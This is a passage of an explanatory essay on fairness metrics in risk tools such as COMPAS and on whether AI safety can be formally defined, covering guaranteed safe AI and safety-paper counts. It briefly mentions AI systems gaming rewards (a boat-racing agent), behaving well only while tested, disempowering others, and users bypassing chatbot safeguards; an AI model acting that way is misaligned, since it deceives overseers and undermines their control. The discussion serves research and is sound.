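The theorem covers any method of assigning risk. A county that replaced COMPAS with judges' own estimates would face the same conflict, though it might be harder to see because judges seldom write their estimates down. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the situation must approach one of the two exceptions as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero.

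They did not recommend any of the three conditions over the others, and the proof gives no reason to. Nor does it show that metrics are useless. The theorem would not be a problem for a court that cared only about calibration. A critic who uses it to argue against metrics also has to claim that justice requires all three conditions. Cooper and Abrams find the incompatibility unsurprising because, outside mathematics, people routinely hold conflicting ideas of fairness and apply them in different settings.

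### Four ways to leave out the surroundings

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a different objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on a metric and a tool could meet it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and workplaces, and that a model is only one component of those systems. Computer scientists learn early to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest. The paper names five traps that this habit leads to: framing, portability, formalism, ripple effect and solutionism. The criticism was partly of the group's own work, since two of its members, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had also worked on the 2015 paper that turned the four-fifths rule into a formula. Selbst and colleagues call most individual papers in the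 field excellent on their own terms.

The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A risk tool produces a score, but a defendant cares whether the judge orders detention. Imagine a tool that wrongly flags 20% of non-reoffenders in each of two groups. If judges override half of those flags in one group and a quarter in the other, they detain 10% of non-reoffenders in the first and 15% in the second. The court's error rates then differ between the groups even though the tool's are equal. Selbst and colleagues cite research showing that judges follow such recommendations inconsistently.

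Programmers like code they can reuse, so some fairness researchers have built modules that fit around any classifier, whether it predicts loan defaults or crime. But each module rests on assumptions, such as that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, and these may be true in one setting and false in another. Even two courts may be too different to share a tool. Selbst and colleagues compare such modules to electrical generators that French engineers designed for West Africa without considering how villages would share them or pay for the power.

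People also change their behaviour when a tool is introduced, which is the ripple effect. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. Defendants may start answering the questionnaire dishonestly. Courts may also change their goals. Legal scholars recognise at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and keeping dangerous people off the streets. A risk score is relevant to the last of these, and judges who see it at every hearing may give the other purposes less weight.

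Solutionism is the assumption that the answer must involve technology. A team that starts with a model can keep adding context to it without ever asking whether to build it. A state could reduce pretrial detention, for example, by releasing everyone charged with a nonviolent offence by default, which would require no risk scores for those people. Selbst and colleagues advise researchers to consider this trap before any of the others.

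### The formalism trap

The dispute over COMPAS shows one half of the formalism trap. Mathematicians can prove that two definitions of fairness conflict, but they can't prove which one to keep. Selbst and colleagues think the choice has to depend on the setting. When an employer screens résumés, a wrong rejection ends the applicant's chances, while a wrong acceptance leads to an unnecessary interview. In criminal justice, they would worry most about false positives, because those keep people locked up. Other people might weigh these errors differently, but their disagreement would be about the consequences for hiring and imprisonment rather than about statistics.

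The more radical half of the case against relying on fairness metrics comes from Selbst and colleagues, who suspect that fairness may have no valid mathematical definition because it is procedural, contextual and contestable.

Fairness is procedural in that the reason for a decision can matter as much as the result. An employer may lawfully fire a woman for being late but not for her race, although she loses her job either way. Statistics might reveal a pattern over hundreds of firings, but a single firing based on race is already illegal. Disparate impact law is procedural too. Selbst and colleagues point out that the 80% threshold is only the first step of the legal inquiry, so it is a mistake to treat it alone as disparate impact.

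Context determines which distinctions are wrong. A teacher who seats pupils alphabetically and one who seats them by race both sort children into groups, and it takes some knowledge of history to see why only the second is wrong. Selbst and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who argues that people make distinctions all the time and that culture determines which are wrongful. The law also sets different rules for schools, employers and landlords.

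Finally, people keep arguing about what fairness requires, and campaigns, court cases and new statutes change the answer. Race-norming went from being a federal practice to being illegal in ten years, and writing software to either standard would have meant taking a side. Selbst and colleagues object to hard-coding such choices without a transparent public process.

Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "rhetorical closure" from the sociology of technology. It describes a group declaring a problem solved, sometimes after redefining it as the problem that its tool can solve. Developers might come to assume that a system is fair because it contains a mathematical model of fairness. This could produce the narrowing that critics of the field describe, but Selbst and colleagues present it as a danger and do not measure how often it had occurred.

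*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews on fairness in software engineering, published between 2017 and 2025. All 45 defined fairness as an absence of discrimination in how results are distributed, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system. One justification was that algorithms "speak mathematics", which closely follows a sentence that Selbst and colleagues had written to describe the trap. Nineteen reviews, including five of those that treated fairness as a formal property, defined it partly by how decisions are made. Among these reviews, the formal definition was thus very common but had not replaced the procedural one. Valença and de Souza Santos contrast the reviews with 25 papers from the human sciences, which emphasise history and power. That comparison is less informative, because they chose the 25 partly for criticising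 engineers' approaches.

The contestability objection seems the weakest of the three when aimed at mathematics in particular. The Civil Rights Act also fixes a definition until somebody amends it, and people can challenge an explicit rule more easily than an unstated one. The procedural objection is harder to answer, though some researchers who use formal methods have tried.

In his doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Ferrara accepts that the usual metrics measure only outcomes. A model might favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the two effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara and his co-authors calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then train a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If it does better than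 chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. This test measures part of the decision process mathematically, but it doesn't cover whether a defence lawyer can dispute the score at a hearing. Selbst and colleagues thought that courts using such scores should provide one.

Ferrara also criticises the habit of comparing one number with a fixed threshold. Suppose an employer hires half of a large group of applicants and decides on ten applicants from a small group by flipping a coin. About 17% of the time, it will hire three or fewer of the ten by chance and so fail the four-fifths rule. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size and can give an inconclusive result when a group is too small.

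### Metrics as diagnostics

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) defends formal work while conceding that technology cannot solve injustice by itself. It describes four things that computing research can still do for people who want social change. Its co-authors include Kleinberg and Raghavan, two of the three people who proved the impossibility theorem.

One role is to diagnose a problem by measuring it precisely. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found that they performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported that they had improved their systems. Further research and advocacy followed, and some governments restricted or banned facial recognition. A metric here helped raise the question of whether anyone should use the technology at all, which solutionism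 is said to suppress.

Computing can also act as a formaliser, because a programmer has to spell out what officials leave vague. At an American bail hearing, the legal concern is that a defendant will flee or violently harm someone before trial. Some risk tools instead predict whether the defendant will miss any court date, and many people miss one because they have no transport or confused the time. Once a designer has written down what the tool predicts, a lawyer or campaigner can see that it predicts the wrong thing. Abebe and colleagues therefore see formalisation as an opportunity for public argument, whereas Selbst and colleagues feared it would end the argument. Both seem possible, and the outcome probably depends on whether outsiders get to see the specification in time to object.

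The remaining roles are rebuttal and synecdoche. Rebuttal means showing the limits of what technical methods can achieve, which describes the impossibility theorem well. Synecdoche means that an algorithm makes an old social problem newly visible, as COMPAS arguably did for racial disparities in American courts.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning: Limitations and Opportunities*, presents the formal criteria together with their limitations. Abebe and colleagues cite it when they argue that definitions of fairness, often presented as solutions to bias, are better understood as diagnostics. Used this way, a gap in false positive rates is a reason to look for a cause, whereas an engineer who treats equal rates as a constraint has to remove the gap, perhaps by moving a cutoff, whether or not anyone knows the cause.

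The reason for preferring diagnosis lies in how little information the metrics use. Carey and Wu explain that the textbook groups most of them under three criteria:

- Independence: the decision has no statistical relationship with a person's group.
- Separation: the decision has no relationship with group among people who have the same outcome. This is the general form of error-rate parity.
- Sufficiency: the outcome has no relationship with group among people who receive the same decision or score. This is the general form of predictive parity.

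All three metrics can be calculated from a table with three columns, for group, decision and outcome. Two companies could have identical tables even though one has few successful women because it trains them badly and the other because it recruits from a course that few women take. Any metric calculated from the table would give both companies the same result, although they need different remedies. If an engineer adjusted the hiring model at each company until the numbers for men and women matched, the first company would still train women badly.

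In the abstract of a talk published by O'Reilly, the Stanford researcher Sharad Goel argued that nearly all the popular definitions of fairness have serious statistical limitations and that using them as design constraints can hurt the groups they were meant to protect. The two groups of 1,000 show one way this could happen. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 17.1% while keeping the same predictive value leaves 171 more of its reoffenders unflagged. If their victims mostly live in the same neighbourhoods, group A bears much of the harm.

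A metric intended as a diagnostic can still become a target. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened to the four-fifths rule, which some practitioners enforce strictly while overlooking other kinds of discrimination. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people have an incentive to optimise it. They also warn that measuring a problem well may not lead anyone to fix it, as with homelessness, whose extent is well known. Treating metrics as diagnostics is therefore good advice for researchers, but whether anyone follows it depends largely on employers, courts and regulators.

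### How close is close enough

Other researchers accept metrics as constraints but question whether the conflict between them matters much in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) note that the impossibility theorem is usually taken to concern exact equality between groups, while practitioners may accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They derived a formula linking accuracy, base rates and the two error rates. Before training a model, a practitioner can enter the base rates and the largest acceptable gaps to check whether any model could stay within them all. They found no simple formula when predictive value replaces accuracy, so they searched for solutions by computer.

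They then looked for such models in five real data sets. Many models came close to parity in false positives, false negatives and predictive value at the same time, even when base rates differed moderately. More models did so when resources were limited, for example when a bank could make only a few loans. This result is compatible with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which concerns gaps that shrink towards zero and rules out little when gaps of ten points are allowed.

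Even the COMPAS dispute looks less hopeless on these terms. With the base rates in ProPublica's tables, the following combination is arithmetically possible, and its overall accuracy would be about the same as that of COMPAS:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 34% | 33% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 32% |
| Predictive value | 65% | 57% |

Every gap is below ten points, compared with gaps of 21 and 20 points in the actual error rates. This doesn't show that anyone could build such a tool from the available data. The tool would probably need a lower cutoff for White defendants than for Black ones, which would be legally and politically contentious for the same reasons as race-norming.

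A more awkward problem is that a tolerance stated in percentage points can be met while the relative gap stays large. Suppose a stricter tool flags few people in the same two groups, A and B, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, it catches only 20% of reoffenders, and 80% of its flags are correct. The false positive rates are then 5% and 2.1%, well within a five-point tolerance, yet an innocent member of group A is still 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. The ratio is the same as before because it depends only on the base rates when the groups have equal predictive values and false negative rates. Flagging few people keeps the false positive rates small, and so the gap between them, which may partly explain why tight resources make parity easier to reach.

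The stricter tool wrongly flags fewer people, which is an improvement, but ProPublica's headline finding was a ratio and would still hold. Bell and colleagues have shown that metrics conflict less often than many researchers had assumed, if someone decides how much inequality to tolerate and whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio. They base their tolerances on what practitioners are comfortable with, and defendants might choose different ones.

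### Changing the decision instead of the score

Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) takes the conflict more seriously. Green argues that each competing definition captures a desirable principle but none captures all of justice, so any algorithm will violate at least one principle that matters. He also finds a significant gap between mathematical evaluations of fairness and what algorithms do in the world. He proposes moving from formal to substantive algorithmic fairness, which aims to reduce injustice in practice and not just to make one isolated decision satisfy a definition.

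The mathematics partly supports this. The impossibility theorem holds base rates fixed, but policy can change them, and the conflict would disappear if they became equal. Better schools or fairer policing might equalize them over decades. Chouldechova's formula for the extra penalty caused by unequal error rates also depends on t_H − t_L, the difference between the penalties for high-risk and low-risk scores, which researchers usually treat as fixed. If that difference falls from twelve months to one, the average extra penalty for Black non-reoffenders falls from two and a half months to about a week, with no change to the score.

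A court could go further and use a high score to offer help. Chouldechova notes that American federal courts already use a different risk tool to decide who needs support in avoiding crime. If a high COMPAS score led to a text message and a lift to the courthouse, a false positive would give someone help they didn't need. The more serious error would be a false negative, which would deny help to someone who needed it. In Broward County, false negatives were more common among White defendants.

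Green's approach does not literally escape the theorem. Some defendants are dangerous, and a judge deciding today whether to detain one must estimate the risk while base rates are still unequal. The approach also gives up the main practical advantage of a metric, which is that an outsider can recalculate it. Two people can check whether a false positive rate is 45% much more easily than they can agree on whether a bail reform has reduced injustice.

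## Arguments over whether AI safety can be defined formally

The word "safety" covers at least two goals, one much easier to define than the other. The first is to prevent AI systems from killing people on a vast scale or escaping human control. The second is to make a system act on human values, which is the most ambitious form of alignment.

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the five traps that Selbst and co-authors had described for fairness research to fair machine learning, AI safety, and work on robots and vehicles that operate around people. They concluded that all three fields are prone to the formalism trap, because the social setting determines whether a metric is valid, even when the mathematics is elegant. Their paper is a short argument for changing how universities train graduate students. It compares the fields' history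 and habits but doesn't measure how often researchers fall into the traps. It also treats safety as a single subject, and the result is more mixed if the two goals are considered separately.

### The five traps, one at a time

Andrus and colleagues credit safety researchers with trying to avoid the framing trap, the mistake of leaving out part of the system that matters. Safety researchers ask whether an AI system has the right objective, as well as how efficiently it pursues it. But the chance of a catastrophe depends on more than the AI. Whether a model could shut down a power grid depends partly on how well the utility protects its controls and who has given the model access to them. Work on human values often leaves out even more. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that alignment researchers have concentrated on one system serving one person. An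 assistant could do exactly what a landlord wants and leave the tenants worse off, and a test of the landlord's satisfaction would miss this.

The portability trap hardly affects the goal of preventing mass death, since a deadly pandemic is a disaster in every country, but it does affect the safeguards. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen may be useless if the same model operates laboratory equipment. Values are harder to transfer between places. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save. People tended to favour saving more lives over fewer, but their answers varied between cultures, and in poorer countries they tended to give more weight to people of high status. A company that averaged these answers would be programming cars with a view of social status that is widespread but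 hard to justify.

Andrus and colleagues think safety researchers consider ripple effects too narrowly. Researchers on automated vehicles, for example, model how the vehicles will change traffic but seldom ask whether they should become the main form of transport. A proof that a system is safe could have its own ripple effect if it persuaded a government to hand over more decisions. The system under test may also react to the test and behave well only while it lasts, a possibility that fairness researchers rarely have to consider. Human values can change too, because people's choices depend on the options that technology gives them. A system that learns what people want may therefore also be changing what they want.

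Solutionism applies to both fairness and safety. A team working out how to make a very powerful system safe has usually assumed that someone should build it. Gabriel and Ghazavi advise technologists to ask early, when they have the most freedom to choose, whether to develop certain technologies at all.

Fairness and AI safety differ most in how well they can be defined formally. Selbst and co-authors doubted that fairness has a valid mathematical definition because it is procedural, contextual and contestable. Mass death is hardly any of these, since a billion deaths would be a catastrophe whatever procedure led to them. Human values are all three. Loss of control is somewhere in between, because a country that lets software run its economy might be delegating a task or surrendering power, depending on whether its citizens agreed to this and can reverse it.

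In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define safety in a way that is far from its ordinary meaning: a safe system is one that never makes a false claim. They define trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability, and they prove that the three are incompatible. Their definition would count a system as safe if it gave a terrorist accurate instructions for a bomb, and as unsafe if it got the date of a battle wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that people use these words in other ways. Their theorem concerns only the strict definitions, so it does not show that AGI must be dangerous.

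### Contested values and contested facts

People who have thought carefully about fairness still disagree about what it is, so agreement on most of the numbers did not settle the dispute over COMPAS. In contrast, almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad. Two biologists who disagree about whether an AI system could help someone start a pandemic mostly disagree about facts, and enough evidence should lead them to agree. This is the best reason to expect safety research to avoid the lasting disputes over definitions found in fairness research, at least for the first goal.

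However, a factual dispute isn't necessarily easier to settle. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) note in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that people still debate whether and when the dangers that concern safety researchers will materialise. If a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800,000, while at one in a billion it is eight. Two people with identical values who differ over these odds could therefore disagree completely about whether to release the system.

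Deciding how much risk to accept still requires value judgments. If the system with the one-in-10,000 risk would also speed up medical research and save two million lives, releasing it looks like a good decision by expected deaths alone. A longtermist would object that extinction also prevents all future generations from existing, and so is far worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Others might say that no company may gamble with everyone's life without asking, whatever the expected benefit. All of them think extinction is bad, but they need a way to decide who sets the limit on risk, which can't be derived from biology.

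The agreement also depends on what people mean by "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish the definition researchers would endorse if asked from the one they apply in practice. Many would say the field tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include discrimination and breaches of privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Safety Conception. They argue that in practice researchers and organisations often use a Catastrophic Conception, which covers only or mainly catastrophic risks from future systems. A third definition, the Engineering Conception, restricts the field to the methods of safety engineering.

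Their evidence is mostly mission statements and definitions, and one of their examples is doubtful. They cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) as defining the safety problem by the threat to human survival. The paper begins with this threat, but it also discusses algorithms that disadvantage certain groups, and it defines the problem as preventing any harmful or dangerous behaviour, whether or not the system is superhuman.

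Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the Safety Conception in practice. They point out that a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so it makes little sense to have separate teams for "ethics" and "safety". They also argue that researchers would prevent more harm if they chose projects purely by how much harm each was likely to prevent. This is nearly true by definition, but nobody can rank the projects without first estimating the disputed probabilities.

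A wider definition would bring contested concepts such as bias into safety research, and agreement about the field's goals would largely disappear. It would still exclude some of what critics of fairness metrics care about most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety work, as they define it, assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure whether it has occurred. Questions about whether a decision-maker has legitimate power, or whether people can challenge a decision, often fall outside that work, so even a very inclusive field of AI safety could offer little to a defendant who wants to dispute a risk score.

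### Whose values an aligned system follows

Gabriel and Ghazavi see fairness and alignment as parts of the same problem. They describe biased tools in courts and hospitals as cases of "social value misalignment", meaning that the tools did not do what society wanted. On this view, COMPAS was arguably an alignment failure before most people had heard of alignment. Modern AI systems make this old problem harder because they are opaque and can find solutions that their designers did not anticipate. For example, a system trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, hitting obstacles and collecting points, without finishing the race.

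Broadly, programmers can give a system values by choosing a moral theory and writing it in, or by letting the system infer what people value from their behaviour or feedback. Engineers who take the first approach have tended to choose versions of utilitarianism because it suits software that maximises a number. The mathematics appears to have influenced the choice of ethics, as critics of formalism would predict. The second approach avoids an explicit choice of theory, and Dean and colleagues think it appeals because it lets designers sidestep the question of which values are at stake. But someone still has to choose the data, and as Gabriel and Ghazavi point out, fairness researchers had already shown how much depends on that choice.

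They don't think a better formula will settle whose values count, so they propose looking for principles that people with different moral and religious beliefs could all endorse. They admit that the groups writing such principles so far have not represented everyone affected. The result might be a set of rules that programmers could implement, but people would have to agree on the rules first.

Jessica Dai is more suspicious of the technical work itself. Her essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, examines a definition by Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, in which a system has "intent alignment" if it is trying to do what a person wants. This definition makes the problem more tractable but assumes that the person's intentions are clear and good. Companies then simplify the problem further. In the usual method, people or another AI compare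 pairs of answers, typically judging how helpful, harmless and honest they are. A separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use its predictions to improve the chatbot.

Each step loses something. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one, a single preference model will tend to score the blunt answer higher for everybody. Dai also thinks the method teaches a chatbot to sound good without necessarily changing its capabilities, although dangerous capabilities were the original concern. The method remains an effective way to make a product that customers like, and she finds it too convenient that the main approaches to alignment suit this purpose so well.

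Her argument shows that companies have a reason to favour this kind of research, but it can't show that the research fails to reduce serious risks, and she doesn't claim that it never will. She wrote when Meta's Llama 2 was new, and she deliberately left out interpretability and monitoring, which have less to do with pleasing customers. But *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same underlying complaint, arguing that most alignment research still leaves "value" undefined or poorly specified and focuses too narrowly on mathematical objectives.

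### Eckersley's impossibility results

Alignment has a counterpart to the impossibility theorems about fairness. It comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare possible populations that differ in size and well-being. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) builds on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no complete ranking of populations can jointly satisfy certain principles that most people find plausible.

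The simplest theorem needs only four worlds. Suppose an excellent life has a welfare of 100 and a life barely worth living has a welfare of 1, 2 or 3:

| World | Population | Welfare per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100 |
| 2 | The same 1 million, plus 999 million others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| 3 | 1 billion | 2 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 3 |

World 2 seems at least as good as World 1, since the original people are better off and the others have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as World 2, because it is perfectly equal and only one person in a thousand loses out. World 4 is better than World 3, since everyone is better off. Together, these judgments imply that World 4 is better than World 1. But many people think that a million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which means that World 1 is at least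 as good as World 4. The four judgments are inconsistent, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Any AI system that ranks all outcomes by giving each a score must reject at least one of these judgments. Learning the scores from human feedback doesn't help, because people hold the same conflicting judgments. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not rank every outcome with certainty, and he calculates how much uncertainty they need.

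One option is to let a system treat some pairs of worlds as impossible to compare. It then has to do so for at least two of the four comparisons, because being certain of three would imply an answer to the fourth that contradicts the remaining principle.

The other option is to give probabilities, so that a system might be 70% sure that one world is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each of them must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n comparisons, at least one must be 1/n or more. Eckersley suggests that a system could act when one option is sufficiently more likely to be the best, and otherwise ask a person. Someone would still have to set that threshold.

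Eckersley connects these results with the work of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, since both sets of theorems show that attractive principles can conflict. Equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the fairness conflict, but nobody could resolve the conflict between the four worlds by collecting better data or changing society, which makes Eckersley's result more troubling for alignment in this respect.

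The problem is much less troubling for the goal of preventing mass death, since a system can follow a rule against killing people without ranking every possible population. It can also arise in systems less capable than a hypothetical superintelligence. For example, a hospital system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests may have to weigh some patients' length of life against other patients' quality of life or fertility.

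Eckersley also suspected that moral certainty makes powerful systems dangerous. He conjectured that an agent certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disable or disempower others, while an uncertain agent would do so only if others threatened a wide range of objectives. If he was right, building in uncertainty would also help prevent loss of control, but he did not prove either conjecture.

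### The case for formal guarantees

Although formalising all human values is difficult, researchers can still try to prove narrower properties of a system, and safety may require such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in a very capable AI system. They write that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it in detail over several months. A tester can find dangerous behaviour but usually can't show that none remains, particularly if an attacker is more skilled or the system can recognise the test.

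They compare AI with aircraft and nuclear power stations, which have to meet much stricter standards than AI does. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. After civil engineers developed a deeper theoretical understanding of bridges, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. They argue that AI developers should likewise have to provide positive, quantitative evidence that a system is safe.

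The proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

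One of the paper's shorter-term examples is a machine for making DNA that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The world model would describe how the machine turns an order into a molecule, and the specification would list the forbidden sequences. The verifier would then prove that no order could make the machine produce one. A regulator wouldn't need to fully understand the machine or the proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check such a proof. Outsiders could also check the result, as they can with a fairness metric.

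A specification of this kind also differs from the objectives that worry Eckersley. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy it completely, so that the system has no reason to keep pursuing a higher score. The DNA machine doesn't have to decide which of two permitted molecules is better for humanity. Because the specification is explicit, people can argue about it before anyone switches the machine on. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society's risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. For example, the public could agree on how often accidents of a given severity may happen. But they concentrate on the technical side and don't explain how the deliberation would work.

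### The specification and the world model

The more a system does, the harder it is to write a specification for it. Another of the paper's examples is a household robot that has to clean, fetch things and move around people while "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Someone would have to translate that phrase into mathematics, which is the same problem fairness researchers had with fairness. They would have to decide, for example, whether the robot harms a person who is trying to stop drinking if it brings them a drink. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people will disagree about borderline cases. They also warn that Goodhart's law applies to measurable proxies for harm.

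They suggest several ways to reduce the difficulty. A team could use more than one specification, let AI systems find cases where two candidate specifications disagree, or choose a conservative rule that forbids some harmless actions to exclude all the dangerous ones. They also reply more broadly that most approaches to safety need a formal statement of what a system should do, so the problem is not unique to theirs. That is a fair defence of guaranteed safe AI against its rivals, but it also means the problem of translation affects a large part of safety research.

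Other critics are more concerned about the world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a guarantee only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof covers n steps and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires reducing the chance of error to about one in a million per step.

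*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that engineers have known about such practical limits for decades, and it is extremely sceptical that proofs will protect anyone from major AI threats in the near term. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write the beliefs down, although they may still be wrong.

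The two objections need different remedies. If the DNA machine's list omits a dangerous virus, a biologist can demonstrate the danger and the manufacturer can add the virus. An experiment could also show that the world model is wrong about how the machine works. But neither kind of evidence would settle whether the household robot should refuse to bring the drink.

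## Publication counts and researchers' own accounts of mainstream uptake

In 2019, three of the main machine learning conferences together accepted nine papers on AI safety. In 2026, two of them accepted 999, and the third had yet to meet. The three are NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These figures come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019. The researchers had a language model read each title and abstract and choose one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

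| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, so the share is a better guide than the count. The share rose about 25-fold and nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, roughly when work begun after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have reached the conferences.

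Some of this growth may be relabelling. Researchers have a reason to mention safety in their abstracts once it is a respectable topic, and the language model classified papers from their abstracts alone. The boundaries between the classes are also unclear. A paper on stopping a chatbot from inventing facts belongs under truthfulness, while one on training it to follow instructions could count as alignment. The study's researchers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes disagree about it. The table therefore shows how often researchers write about safety, but not how much of that writing is relevant to existential risk.

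### What the conferences accept

The same classification divides the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics, which differ enormously in size:

| Topic | Papers | What the research tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Explain what happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Train a model to behave as intended |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Keep a model working when someone tampers with its input |
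| Red-teaming | 286 | Attack a model to find its faults |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Help people supervise work they cannot easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Measure whether a model could do serious harm |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Study models that mislead their users or developers |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Work out rules for developers and governments |
| Control | 9 | Limit the damage even if a model works against its operators |
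| Biorisk | 3 | Reduce the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks |

The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers. A student can usually study them with a model that is free to download, and can often report the result as a score. This fits the warning's first claim, that a field narrows to what its methods can handle. The trend over time fits it less well, because conference safety research covers more questions than it did five years ago. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring then grew from almost nothing.

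The count of nine papers on control may also understate how many people work on it, because much safety research never goes to a conference and the classification leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. Transformer quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complaining that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

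Companies also hold some work back. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A topic could therefore look neglected in conference papers because it embarrasses companies.

Publication counts depend partly on luck in peer review. In a 2014 experiment at NIPS, two committees independently reviewed the same tenth of the submissions, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. This luck should largely cancel out over hundreds of interpretability papers, but it could easily have changed the count of papers on control from nine to five or fifteen.

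### Who writes the safety papers

The warning's fourth claim is that a field grows by adding researchers who do not share its founders' aim. The best available figures come from a second pass over the safety papers, in which the researchers searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in five of the nine papers from 2019 (56%) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve (16%).

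Nine papers are too few for a good baseline, but the totals allow a better one. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers from all years had such a link. If the yearly figures count links in the same way, about 450 of the 1,350 papers before 2026 had one, or a third. Missing data can hardly explain the fall from a third to 16%. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and they could not retrieve 45 papers from 2026. Even if all 45 had links, correcting for both problems would raise the 2026 share only to about a fifth.

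Papers linked to the organisations on the list rose from 5 to 150 a year, while papers without such links rose from 4 to 804. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the field's own institutions, as the claim predicts.

A link is weak evidence of motive, so it doesn't establish whether the newcomers have a different aim. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff appear on 107, 74 and 51 of the papers. An engineer at one of these companies who dismisses the risk of extinction still counts as an insider, while a doctoral student who worries about it but has no grant from a safety funder counts as an outsider. The search for funders is a little more informative about the founders' reach. In total, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has close ties to effective altruism, while ten credit the next philanthropic funder.

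### How the definition changes the count

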